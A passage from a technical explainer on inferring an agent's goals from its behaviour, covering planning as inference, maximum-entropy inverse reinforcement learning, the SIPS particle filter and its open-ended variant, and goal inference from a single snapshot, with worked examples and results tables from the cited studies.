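Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in their maze of doors, keys and gems, where each key can be used only once. In one run, the agent walked past two keys it would need later and spent its only key on the first door guarding the blue gem, which put all three gems out of reach. The cost-based recogniser had already ruled out the red gem, but it then returned to giving all three gems equal probability. In another run, the agent blocked its way to the blue gem while the yellow one remained reachable, and the recogniser inferred that the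 agent wanted the yellow gem.

Mistakes the agent can undo cause a milder version of the problem. When the agent set off in the wrong direction and had to turn back for a key, every plan for the blue gem that included the detour was much longer than the optimal one. The recogniser gave blue a very low probability and kept it low for several steps after the agent turned round. Lowering β would help it recover but also make it learn less from every sensible step. It is better to model an agent that plans only a little way ahead, because such an agent can want the blue gem and still waste the key.

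### Planning as inference

Planning as inference produces a probability distribution over all plans rather than a single good plan. It uses the same mathematics as any other model with hidden variables. Hagai Attias proposed an early version in 2003, in which the observer fixes the first and last states of a sequence and infers the actions in between. Deepak Verma and Rajesh Rao, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey, and later Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint developed the idea further. The version below follows Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

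A model of states and actions contains no costs, so the first step is to add them. Levine attaches a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to every time step and defines

P(optimal = yes | state, action) = exp(−β × cost of the action)

The variable turns costs into probabilities, so that it is more likely to be "yes" for actions with lower costs. It doesn't correspond to anything in the world. If the observer conditions on "yes" at every step, the probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(−β × total cost), as long as each action has only one possible outcome.

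To get from paths to actions, let m(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on comes out as "yes", given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Suppose that a leads to state s′. Then

m(s, a) = exp(−β × cost of a) × m(s′)

The value of a state, m(s), is the average of m(s, a) over the available actions, because the model treats all actions as equally likely before conditioning. Levine drops the constant that turns the sum into an average, so m(s) becomes the sum of m(s, a) over all actions. The computation works backwards from the end of the task, calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

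Taking logarithms, with Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s), gives

Q(s, a) = −β × cost of a + V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions

This pair of equations is the soft Bellman backup. The ordinary Bellman backup, which value iteration repeats, replaces the second line with the maximum of Q. The two agree closely when one action is much better than the rest. For example, with Q-values of −2 and −10, the soft version gives −1.9997 and the maximum is −2. With two equally good actions at −2, the soft version gives −1.31, because a second good action raises the value.

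Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action as m(s, a) ÷ m(s), or exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This has the form of Boltzmann rationality, except that Q covers every way of continuing after the action instead of only the best one.

The soft version converges at the same rate as the standard one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so it doesn't make planning faster. Its benefit is that the same model can be used to find good actions for a known goal and to infer the goal behind known actions. Any approximate inference technique can then be applied to either problem.

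### The goal posterior as a ratio

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives the same distribution over paths by a different argument. Among the distributions that match the observed behaviour on average, it selects the one with maximum entropy, because that one makes no further assumptions. Under this distribution, paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases.

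Let Z(x → goal) be the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all paths from x to the goal. This is the quantity m from the last derivation, for one particular goal. Suppose the observer has watched the agent go from s to x. Every complete path to the goal that begins this way consists of the observed part and some continuation, so

P(observed path | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the observed path) × Z(x → goal) ÷ Z(s → goal)

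The cost of the observed path is the same for every goal and cancels when the observer normalises. What is left is

P(goal | path from s to x) ∝ P(goal) × Z(x → goal) ÷ Z(s → goal)

In the nine-square grid, each step multiplies the weight of a path by 0.1. The goal has Z = 1, and the Z of every other square is a tenth of the sum of its neighbours' values. Repeating this update until the numbers stop changing gives, for three of the squares:

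| Goal | Z from s | Z from x | Z from the square left of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.00326 | 0.0213 | 0.1032 |
| M | 0.01118 | 0.1053 | 0.0211 |
| R | 0.00326 | 0.0213 | 0.0033 |

After the move from s to x, the ratio is 0.1053 ÷ 0.01118 = 9.4 for M and 0.0213 ÷ 0.00326 = 6.5 for each corner. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.42 for M and 0.29 for each of L and R. If the agent then moves left, the observer divides the values in the last column by the same starting values and gets 0.92 for L, 0.05 for M and 0.03 for R.

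Comparing two plans gave M a probability of 0.50 after the first move. Most of the difference comes from L and R. Two of the three shortest paths from s to L begin with a move up, so an agent that wants L should make this move about two times in three. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives one half because it uses only one plan of each kind.

The observer fills in the table once per goal, before the agent moves. After that, each observation takes one lookup and one division per goal. When there are many goals and few observations, the observer can instead run one pass outwards from s and another from each new position, because a single pass gives the sums for all the goals. These sums include paths that go through the goal and come back to it, but the extra paths multiply the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, which cancels.

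The path drops out of this formula too, as it did for Masters and Sardina. When β is large, the shortest path dominates each sum, so the ratio depends on the cost from x to the goal minus the cost from s to the goal. This is their formula, except that Z also counts how many paths tie for shortest. Both methods therefore fail in the same way when the agent makes its own goal unreachable, since Z is then zero for that goal.

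The sum over all paths can also be infinite. On a large open grid with four moves, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by up to four, so the total weight of paths of a given length shrinks as the length grows only if β times the cost of a step is more than about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. To model a sloppier agent, with a lower β, the observer has to limit the length of the paths.

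### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on a network of over 300,000 road segments, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers. They learned the drivers' preferences for different kinds of road and turn from part of the data, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. The model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that applied Boltzmann rationality to each turn separately.

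They explain the gap with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. If drivers choose turn by turn, they take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas the model of whole paths gives each route a probability of one third. A driver who knows the city may well compare complete routes, but someone exploring it for the first time can't. The statistically significant but fairly small improvement for taxi drivers therefore doesn't settle which model suits other agents.

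To infer destinations, the researchers applied the ratio to trips ending at one of five places around the city. In their example, the taxi has been heading west, which makes the three eastern destinations very unlikely. The other two fit the route about equally well, so the choice between them depends mostly on the prior, which is based on where taxis usually go. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* later used the same kind of model to help robots move around people without getting in their way.

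### Luck and choice

Everything so far assumes that actions have certain outcomes. When they don't, conditioning on success distorts the model of the world as well as the agent's actions. Levine shows that the backup becomes

Q(s, a) = −β × cost of a + log of the expected value of exp(V(s′))

Suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge, with a Q-value of −5, or jump. The jump has a 1 per cent chance of success (V = 0) and otherwise ends in disaster (V = −20). Its expected value is −19.8, so a sensible agent takes the bridge. But the logarithm above comes to −4.6, because the small chance of success dominates the sum. The model therefore predicts that the agent will jump 60 per cent of the time.

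This happens because the observer conditioned on everything going well, and a jump goes well only by luck. The model treats this luck as if the agent could choose it. In goal inference, the error makes sensible behaviour look like evidence against the goal. An agent that walks to the bridge gets a likelihood of only 0.40 under the goal of crossing the river, when it should be almost 1.

Levine's repair is to hold the transition probabilities fixed at their true values and let only the agent's choices vary. Among all the ways of choosing actions in the real world, the observer looks for the one whose paths come closest to the distribution conditioned on success. This is a case of variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The result is

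Q(s, a) = −β × cost of a + the expected value of V(s′)

With this backup, the jump has a Q-value of −19.8, and the model gives it a probability of less than one in two million. The computation is no harder than before.

Ziebart and colleagues instead assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. In the backward pass, this produces the same optimistic backup that Levine corrects. The assumption does little harm on roads, where a turn nearly always leads where the driver intended, but it would be a poor model of someone driving on ice.

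*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also objects that the usual method doesn't validly infer which actions are optimal when the agent is unsure how its world works. Agents built this way can explore badly. An observer can mostly ignore this problem if they know the map and assume the agent knows it too, but not if the agent is new to the environment.

### How large the world can be

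A backward pass needs a value for every state, for each goal. That is manageable for a few hundred thousand road segments, but the hacking scenario that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used has about 10³⁰ states. Value iteration, which also needs a value for every state, took five hours to start up on that scenario and still gave the true goal a probability of 0.05, no better than guessing among the 20 goals.

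Classical planners can work in such a world because they search only the states that look promising. In Ramírez and Geffner's version of the scenario, with 15 goals on average, the greedy planner solved all 30 or so planning problems in four to six seconds, and the true goal was always among those rated most likely. Unlike the words in Block Words, the hacker's goals are easy to tell apart by their costs, so even rough plans were good enough.

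## Particle filtering over goals and partial plans

Cost-based recognisers need a complete plan for every goal, but the agent may never have made one. Someone leaving for work may plan only as far as the front door, then discover on the doorstep that the keys are inside. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, assumes that the agent plans a few steps at a time. The observer then has less planning to simulate, and can explain mistakes caused by not planning far enough ahead.

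### An agent that stops planning early

The agent in this model starts with a goal and no plan. It draws a random search budget, examines that many states, and adopts the path to the last state it picked, even if that state is far from the goal. It follows this partial plan to the end, then draws a new budget and plans from there. It also replans if it reaches a state the plan did not cover. In one example from the paper, the first search produces two actions and the second produces three, so the agent plans only twice in five steps.

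The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. In the main experiments, the agent continues with probability 0.95 after each state it examines, and stops the second time it fails to continue. It examines 38 states on average. About one search in ten covers fewer than 10 states, and about one in 28 covers 100 or more. A reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that a suitable shape is not enough reason to choose a distribution, and asked what the "failures" correspond to in an actual planner.

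The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. At each step, A* examines the state with the lowest f, which is the length of the path to that state plus a rough estimate (a heuristic) of the distance left to the goal. The modelled agent instead picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f ÷ γ). The main experiments set γ to 0.1, so a state whose f is higher by 1 is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely to be picked. At that setting the noise does little except break ties, and most of the agent's mistakes come from the limited search budget and the heuristic. In the maze of doors, keys and gems, for example, the heuristic counts the squares to the gem and ignores walls and doors. Walking up to a locked door can therefore look like progress even if opening it uses up a key that the agent will need later.

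This model can make a run of wrong steps much more probable than Boltzmann rationality does. Suppose the agent takes five steps the wrong way along a corridor before turning back. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, each wrong step has probability 0.12, so all five have a probability of about 1 in 40,000. A short-sighted planner can take all five steps because of a single bad plan. If it makes such a plan one time in ten, the run has probability 0.1, and the observer has little reason to abandon the true goal.

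SIPS can therefore interpret the failed run in which the agent wasted its only key. It inferred that the blue gem was the goal when the agent turned towards the first door, and this inference did not change after the gem was out of reach. An observer based on value iteration and Boltzmann rationality rated the red gem as more likely, and stopped updating once no gem was reachable.

### Tracking many hypotheses at once

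The observer doesn't see the agent's plans, and may see the state of the world only through noisy sensors. The posterior therefore requires a sum over everything hidden:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × the sum, over every sequence of states, plans and actions, of the product over all time steps of

P(observation | state) × P(state | previous state, action) × P(action | state, plan) × P(plan | state, previous plan, goal)

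The first factor in the product describes the sensors, the second the world, the third how the agent follows its plan, and the fourth the planner. The number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so the observer cannot compute the sum exactly.

SIPS approximates it with sequential Monte Carlo, also known as a particle filter. A particle is one complete hypothesis. Here it consists of a goal, a plan, and a simulated copy of the world in which the agent follows that plan. The algorithm has five steps:

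1. Sample a goal for each particle from the prior, and give every particle the same weight.
2. When an observation arrives, extend each particle by one time step. If its plan already covers that step, just carry out the next action. Otherwise, run the noisy search to extend the plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state of the particle's simulated world.
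4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, then make the weights equal again.
5. Rejuvenate: try changing the goals or plans of the resampled particles, so that they do not all remain copies of a few survivors.

The observer repeats steps 2 to 5 for each new observation. The probability of a goal is the total weight of its particles divided by the total weight of all particles.

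The savings come from step 2. If the average plan lasts five actions, only about a fifth of the particles need a search at any one time.

Step 3 heavily penalizes particles that mispredict the agent's position. The experiments assumed sensor noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a particle whose simulated agent is one square away from the real one has its weight cut by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. A wrong step in the corridor at β = 1 counts against a goal by a factor of only e², or about 7. SIPS can learn a lot from a single observation, but it needs at least one particle that has the right goal and predicts almost exactly where the agent goes.

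To decide when to resample, the observer scales the weights to add up to one, then calculates the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Thirty particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 30. If five of them share all the weight equally, it is 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues resampled when the effective sample size fell below a quarter of the number of particles, which is 7.5 for thirty particles. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which uses particles in a planner for robots, sets the threshold at half the number of particles.

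Resampling concentrates computation on hypotheses that still fit, but a goal that loses all its particles stays at probability zero unless it is proposed again. Rejuvenation can restore it by changing particles in one of two ways. The first proposes a new goal, favoring goals close to the agent's latest position. The second finds roughly when a particle's path diverged from the observed one and replans from there. The observer accepts each change with a probability that depends on how well the new hypothesis explains the observations, corrected for any bias in how changes are proposed. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, the basic move of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples a distribution by a random walk.

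The researchers built SIPS with Gen, a probabilistic programming system. They wrote the agent as a program that makes random choices, and Gen calculated the acceptance probabilities. They described each task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input format for classical planners, so the same algorithm can work on a maze or a computer network, given a different PDDL description and a suitable heuristic.

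### Speed and accuracy in 2020

The experiments used the taxi puzzle (Taxi), the maze (Doors, Keys & Gems) and the hacking scenario (Intrusion Detection), in which each goal is a set of attacks on up to ten servers. They also used a version of Block Words with about 100,000 states and five candidate words, read from the top down.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that runs value iteration for every goal and then applies Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann likelihood. Most tasks were too large for ordinary value iteration, so the team updated randomly chosen states and stopped after 250,000 updates (10,000 in Taxi). They also tested an "oracle" version that knew the test paths in advance and updated only the states on them. Nobody could use the oracle on a live agent, but it shows how accurate a Boltzmann observer can be when it plans well.

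The average time per step, with the start-up time spread over the steps, was:

| Task | SIPS | Value iteration | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 2.55 s | 0.16 s | 0.12 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.86 s | 154 s | 7.01 s |
| Block Words | 4.15 s | 63.6 s | 2.12 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 28.0 s | 1,069 s | 6.00 s |

SIPS was about 180 times faster than value iteration in the maze and 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection. It was 16 times slower in Taxi, where there is little to plan, but it still visited only 1,429 states there, while value iteration made 10,000 updates. The two methods ran in different programming languages and on different computers, so the times only roughly indicate how much computation each algorithm needs.

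SIPS was also too slow to run in real time on most of the tasks. In Intrusion Detection, it took more than six minutes to start and then 6.6 seconds per action. The maze was the only task where it took less than a second per action after starting up.

The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first:

| Task | SIPS, after ¼ of the actions | Oracle, after ¼ | SIPS, after ¾ | Value iteration, after ¾ | Oracle, after ¾ |
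|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53 | 42 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74 | 44 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block Words | 78 | 73 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 65 | 94 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

SIPS was ahead of the oracle in three of the four tasks after a quarter of the actions, but behind in all four after three quarters. Ordinary value iteration therefore failed in the larger tasks mostly because of poor planning, and a Boltzmann observer that plans well can do better than SIPS if it sees enough actions.

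SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability than the oracle did, even when it ranked that goal first less often. In Intrusion Detection, after three quarters of the actions, the average probability was 0.87 for SIPS and 0.53 for the oracle. Part of this gap comes from the oracle baseline's settings. It gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay, so all its Q-values were between 0 and 1. With β = 1, no action could be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another, so the observer could only become confident slowly.

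When the hacker acted suboptimally, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 after both half and three quarters of the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.41 each time. Probabilities that average 0.80 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. So in about a fifth of the runs, SIPS had put almost all its probability on a wrong goal, and further evidence did not correct it. The slow cost-based recogniser made no such mistakes.

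Resampling can remove every particle for the true goal. Rejuvenation is meant to prevent this, but the speed and accuracy tests left it out because it is hard to tune and needs extra planning. The examples of failed plans did use it, with 30 particles per goal instead of 10. The published speeds therefore don't include the time rejuvenation takes.

### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

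In most of these tests, SIPS had an unusual advantage because it interpreted the suboptimal paths using the same agent model, with the same settings, that had produced them. One reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called this circular. The researchers responded with tests in which the agent differed from the observer's model, and several reviewers raised their scores. The area chair still asked the researchers to acknowledge the assumption of a known planner as a limitation.

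The table gives the percentage of runs in which SIPS ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions:

| Who produced the paths | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that match the model | 73 | 87 |
| Agents that plan perfectly | 80 | 80 |
| Agents that follow a Boltzmann policy | 58 | 82 |
| Agents that give up planning much sooner | 53 | 70 |
| Five people | 79 | 73 |

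The result for people is encouraging because their planner is unknown, but five volunteers are a small sample. The agents that give up sooner examine an average of eight states instead of 38. When the observer assumed the correct average of eight, its results rose from 53 to 73 per cent in the maze and from 70 to 80 per cent in Block Words.

Assuming the wrong heuristic reduced accuracy more. In Block Words, when the agent used a good heuristic and SIPS assumed the same one, SIPS ranked the true word first 77 per cent of the time. This fell to 33 per cent when SIPS instead assumed a crude heuristic that only counts how many parts of the goal are still missing. Random guessing among the five words would give 20 per cent. When the agent used the crude heuristic, SIPS reached only 37 per cent even when it correctly assumed that heuristic, because the agent's behaviour was close to random.

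Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two kinds of error to the agent model. The agent can slip while carrying out an action, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In their example, someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for their keys seems to have slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop seems to have planned badly. In one Block Words example, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". A Boltzmann observer favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there, whereas the extended model identifies "paer" as a misspelling of "pear".

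Modeling more kinds of error requires tracking more hypotheses. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles per goal and averaged ten runs, in total 100 times as many particles as in the 2020 speed tests. Overall, their model matched people's judgments better than the Boltzmann model did, though it did slightly worse for simple slips.

### Searching only around the agent

Later versions of SIPS replaced the noisy A* search with real-time heuristic search, which is designed for agents that must act before they can finish planning. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes a leading method of this kind. The agent first searches outwards from its current state up to a fixed limit. It then works backwards through the states it has examined, replacing each state's heuristic estimate with the cost of the best next action plus the estimate for the state that action leads to.

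The agent keeps these improved estimates for later searches. Suppose a gem is three squares away behind a wall, and the route around the wall takes 11 steps. The original heuristic estimates the distance as 3, so the agent heads for the wall. The search finds that the squares along the wall don't lead through it, so their estimates rise. After a few rounds, the route around the wall looks shorter and the agent takes it.

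In this version, the agent chooses its actions by Boltzmann rationality, using its current estimates of the cost-to-go in place of the true values. It can still be short-sighted, because the estimates are poor until the search corrects them. But the search is deterministic, so the observer needs to simulate only one planner per goal instead of sampling many plans. If the observer can list all the goals, no sampling is necessary and the posterior is exact for this agent model. The table-laying assistant of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues works this way.

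*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the amount of computation as O(GBT), where G is the number of goals, B is the search budget at each step, and T is the number of actions. The formula does not include the size of the world. With three goals, a budget of 100 and ten actions, the observer needs at most 3,000 search steps.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results for planning, because the observer avoids the hard problem by assuming that the agent doesn't solve it either. If the agent does plan far ahead, its actions can look like mistakes. For example, if a chess player sacrifices a queen to force checkmate ten moves later, an observer who looks only three moves ahead would see a player who seems to be trying to lose.

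Xuan (Zhi-Xuan in the 2020 paper) reports speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second for SIPS. The faster end corresponds to a maze example that took 13.3 milliseconds per step, about 1/65 of the 2020 average for the maze task. Better software probably contributed to the speedup. PDDL.jl, which Xuan wrote to interpret PDDL descriptions, runs up to 36 times as fast as two other planning systems and comes within a factor of ten of the fastest.

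Xuan also describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. Of the 2020 tasks, only the maze supports that range: SIPS was about 180 times faster on average and 1,000 times faster at start-up. In Block Words it was 15 times faster on average. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), reports that SIPS now runs faster than real time and can handle hundreds of possible goals. Handling that many goals takes more than a faster planner, because the computation still grows in proportion to G.

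### Goals too numerous to list

Nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words. If the observer doesn't know which words are candidates, it has to consider all of them. With 800 goals, ten actions and a budget of 100 search steps per goal for each action, that takes 800 × 10 × 100 = 800,000 search steps.

Open-ended SIPS, the version of SIPS in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, considers only goals suggested by the agent's progress. Similarly, someone who sees a person boil a kettle thinks of tea without first checking everything else the person might do in a kitchen. In Block Words, an n-gram model suggests ways to complete a partly built word, using word frequencies to learn which letters tend to occur together. The model usually starts from the tower that the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model considers whether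 the agent was trying to reach a block further down. Each suggestion takes well under a millisecond.

Some completions come up more often than others, so the observer has to correct for the bias. The rule that generates the suggestions is called the proposal. The observer gives each suggested goal an importance weight:

weight = P(goal and observed actions) ÷ P(the proposal suggests the goal)

Suppose the agent has built "ink", and the proposal suggests "pink" half the time and "sink" a tenth of the time. If the two words have the same prior and explain the actions equally well, they should have the same posterior probability. In ten suggestions, "pink" appears about five times and "sink" about once. Each "pink" gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each "sink" a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so both words have a total weight of about 10.

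Inverse planning then removes words that the actions make implausible. In the paper's example, the agent puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the proposal suggests "pink". The agent then stacks *t* on *p*. The tower still reads "ink", so a method that only completes words would keep suggesting "pink". But somebody who wanted to spell "pink" would have picked up *p*. Picking up *t* wastes two moves, and putting it on *p* wastes two more, because the agent will have to take it off again. At β = 1, these two mistakes make "pink" about 55 (e⁴) times less likely than a word for which both moves were sensible, so the next resampling step will probably drop it.

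At each step, the observer proposes N new goals, weighs them against all the actions so far, updates the weights of the goals it already has, and resamples so that at most N remain. If a goal is first proposed at step 7, the observer has to simulate the planner from the beginning to account for the six earlier actions. With ten proposals per step and a limit of 100 search steps per action, the new goals need up to 10 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 search steps over ten actions. Updating up to ten existing goals at each of the last nine steps takes up to another 9,000. The total is at most 64,000 search steps, compared with 800,000 for all 800 goals.

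Open-ended SIPS saves the most search steps when there are few observations, because replaying past actions makes the number of steps grow with the square of T. By this count, it would need as many steps as using the full list after about 157 actions. In practice, the number grows more slowly because open-ended SIPS can reuse calculations for goals it has already proposed.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tested the method on 16 Block Words puzzles with between 145 and 807 possible words. With the faster of two search settings, the results on a laptop were:

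| Method | Time per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 7.31 s | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | 0.08 s | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 20 | 0.44 s | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 50 | 0.95 s | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals without inverse planning, N = 50 | 0.003 s | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The probabilities are low because they are averages over each whole puzzle, including the early steps, when hundreds of words are still possible. Open-ended SIPS did slightly better than the full calculation it approximates, probably because its proposals favour words that build on the visible tower, and the true word was often one of these.

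Two particles gave almost the same average accuracy as 50, but individual runs varied much more. An assistant runs the filter only once while it watches a person, so it can't rely on the average. Xuan's quoted speed of 0.08 seconds per action for open-ended SIPS is for two particles. Twenty particles take 0.44 seconds per action and give much steadier answers.

Accuracy depended more on the search budget than on the number of particles. A slower search setting, which uses A* and updates the estimates after every action, raised the probability of the true word to about 0.20, at 2.14 seconds per action with 20 particles. Proposal quality also mattered. With two particles, proposals that completed a randomly chosen tower gave the true word a probability of 0.115, compared with 0.163 for proposals that started from the most recent tower. With 50 particles, the probabilities were closer, at 0.160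 and 0.176.

### Missing goals and false certainty

Importance weights can correct for a goal that the proposal rarely generates, but not for one it hasn't generated at all. In one puzzle, the agent was spelling "chump", but its actions also fitted more common words such as "jump" and "hump". With two particles, open-ended SIPS mostly failed to propose "chump" until the last step, whereas the full calculation gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior. Until the true goal is proposed, the filter divides all the probability among wrong goals, and the normalised probabilities don't show that the true one is missing.

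*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this problem to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, and the robot computes its next action for each one. It then measures how closely the person's joystick movements agree with each action. If the person is steering away from all of them, the robot gives back full control, on the assumption that either the goal or its own way of pursuing it is wrong.

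The robot collects proposals from the language model until the estimated chance that the next one will be new falls to 5 per cent. A low estimate can show that the model has few new proposals left, but not that the person's goal is among those collected. In a study with 12 participants, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives. Participants using it completed their tasks about as quickly and as often as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering.

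Fu and colleagues cap the weight of any goal at 0.95 to avoid the false certainty that affected SIPS in Intrusion Detection. Suppose there are two goals, and each observation changes the odds by a factor of e². After ten observations in favour of the first goal, an ordinary Bayesian observer would need ten against it to return to even odds. With the cap, the odds can't go above 19 to 1, so two contrary observations are enough to make the second goal more likely. This helps when people change their minds, but the weights are no longer exact posterior probabilities, and the robot can never be more than 95 per cent sure of a goal.

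*Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) handles goals that can lie anywhere in a continuous space. To save time, it estimates the agent's state for each particle with a Kalman filter, a formula for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, instead of sampling the state. A particle's goal never changes, so the method regularly replaces some particles with new ones that have random goals to keep the whole space covered. Random replacement works less well for goals such as words or recipes, because a random combination of parts is seldom a sensible goal.

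All versions of SIPS also need a symbolic model of the environment. Somebody has to write down the relevant facts and the effects of every action, and the observer has to recognise those facts in its observations. This is easy for a maze or a set of blocks, but much harder for a kitchen or a website. The 2020 experiments also assumed that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent knows how its world works. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025), a research plan, proposed a new modelling language for web pages so that an assistant could infer users' goals on them. It also lists open-ended goal inference across different kinds of task as future work, since an n-gram model of English words can't be used to guess what someone might be cooking.

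## When the observer cannot see the actions or does not know the agent's beliefs

The methods so far all require observations of the agent's actions, and nearly all assume that the agent knows where everything is. In practice, observers often can't see the actions or can't assume that the agent has this knowledge. A security camera may capture only a single frame of someone crossing a car park, so the observer has to consider every route that could have led to it. When a guest looking for scissors opens three wrong drawers, the observer has to consider everything the guest might believe about the drawers.

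### Goals from a single snapshot

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, replace the probability of the actions with the probability of finding the agent in the observed state x:

P(x | goal) = the sum, over every start s and every path from s to the goal, of P(s) × P(path | s, goal) × P(x | path)

They write this as an integral, which also covers continuous states. P(path | s, goal) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the path's steps. P(x | path) is zero if the path misses x. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the path's length, because the snapshot could have been taken at any point along the path.

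An agent is in a corridor of 11 squares, with goal A on the first square and goal B on the last. It takes the shortest path to its goal and may have started on any of the nine squares in between. The observer sees it two squares from A. If it wants A, eight of the nine starts lead through that square, but if it wants B, only two do. After weighting each path by the inverse of the number of squares on it, the posterior for A is 0.87, even though the observer has not seen the agent move.

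On a small grid, a computer can add up these paths without listing them. A maze with keys or a table of lettered blocks soon has too many states for that, so the observer has to sample paths instead. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (2020), Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger used rejection sampling. They picked a start at random, simulated the agent until it reached the goal, and counted the path only if it passed through x. In a 7-by-7 grid with two possible starts, they drew over 300,000 paths per goal.

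Most of those paths are wasted. In the earlier example, the agent walks ten squares east and ten north, and only 100 of its 184,756 shortest routes pass through the square one east and nine north of the start. If the agent picks among these routes at random, the observer would have to simulate about 1,850 walks to hit that square once, and about 185,000 to hit it 100 times, which gives an estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent.

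### Tracing paths backwards

Chandra and colleagues sample only paths that go through x, building each one from a past part and a future part that meet there. The future part is easy, because they can simulate the agent from x to the goal. The past part is harder, because there may be a huge number of possible starting points, and an agent simulated from one of them is unlikely to pass through x. For example, someone driving to work could live anywhere in the city.

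The sampler therefore extends the past part backwards from x, one step at a time, so that it is a path to x wherever it stops. Many backward steps would make no sense for an agent with that goal, so the sampler chooses the more plausible ones more often. It corrects for this bias with an importance weight, which here is the probability of the step divided by the probability that the sampler chose it.

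In the corridor at β = 1, an agent that wants A steps onto x with probability 0.88 from the square to the right of x and 0.12 from the square to the left. If the sampler picks each of these squares half the time, the weights are 1.76 and 0.24. If it picks the right-hand square 80 per cent of the time, they are 1.1 and 0.6. The average weight is 1 in both cases, but more even weights give a steadier estimate from the same number of samples.

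The sampler also needs a rule for when to stop, since the agent may have been wandering for any length of time and a fixed limit would leave out long paths. In a method called Russian roulette, the sampler stops at each step with a fixed probability, such as 0.1, and divides the path's weight by the probability of stopping at that length. This keeps the average correct by giving more weight to longer paths, which are sampled less often. For example, the probability of stopping after exactly three steps back is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073, so the sampler multiplies the weight of such a path by 1 ÷ 0.073, or about 13.7.

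Random stopping works badly when the agent could have started in only a few states. If the observer knows that the agent set out from a red house, most backward paths stop somewhere else and contribute nothing. So the sampler can also simulate paths forwards from red houses and store the states they visit. When a backward path reaches one of these states, the sampler joins the two paths.

These techniques come from computer graphics. To render a scene, a program adds up the paths that light can take from the lamps to the camera. Few rays from a lamp reach the camera, so renderers trace rays backwards from the camera until they hit a lamp. A lamp corresponds to a possible start, each bounce to an action, and a camera pixel to the observed state. When objects block the camera's view of the lamps, renderers trace paths from both ends and join them.

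Backward tracing also reduces planning, because the sampler uses action probabilities only near the states it visits. For tasks with a single goal state, Chandra and colleagues compute the costs as needed with A* search, instead of running value iteration over every state. They search backwards from the goal, so each new search can reuse most of the earlier work.

### How good ten samples are

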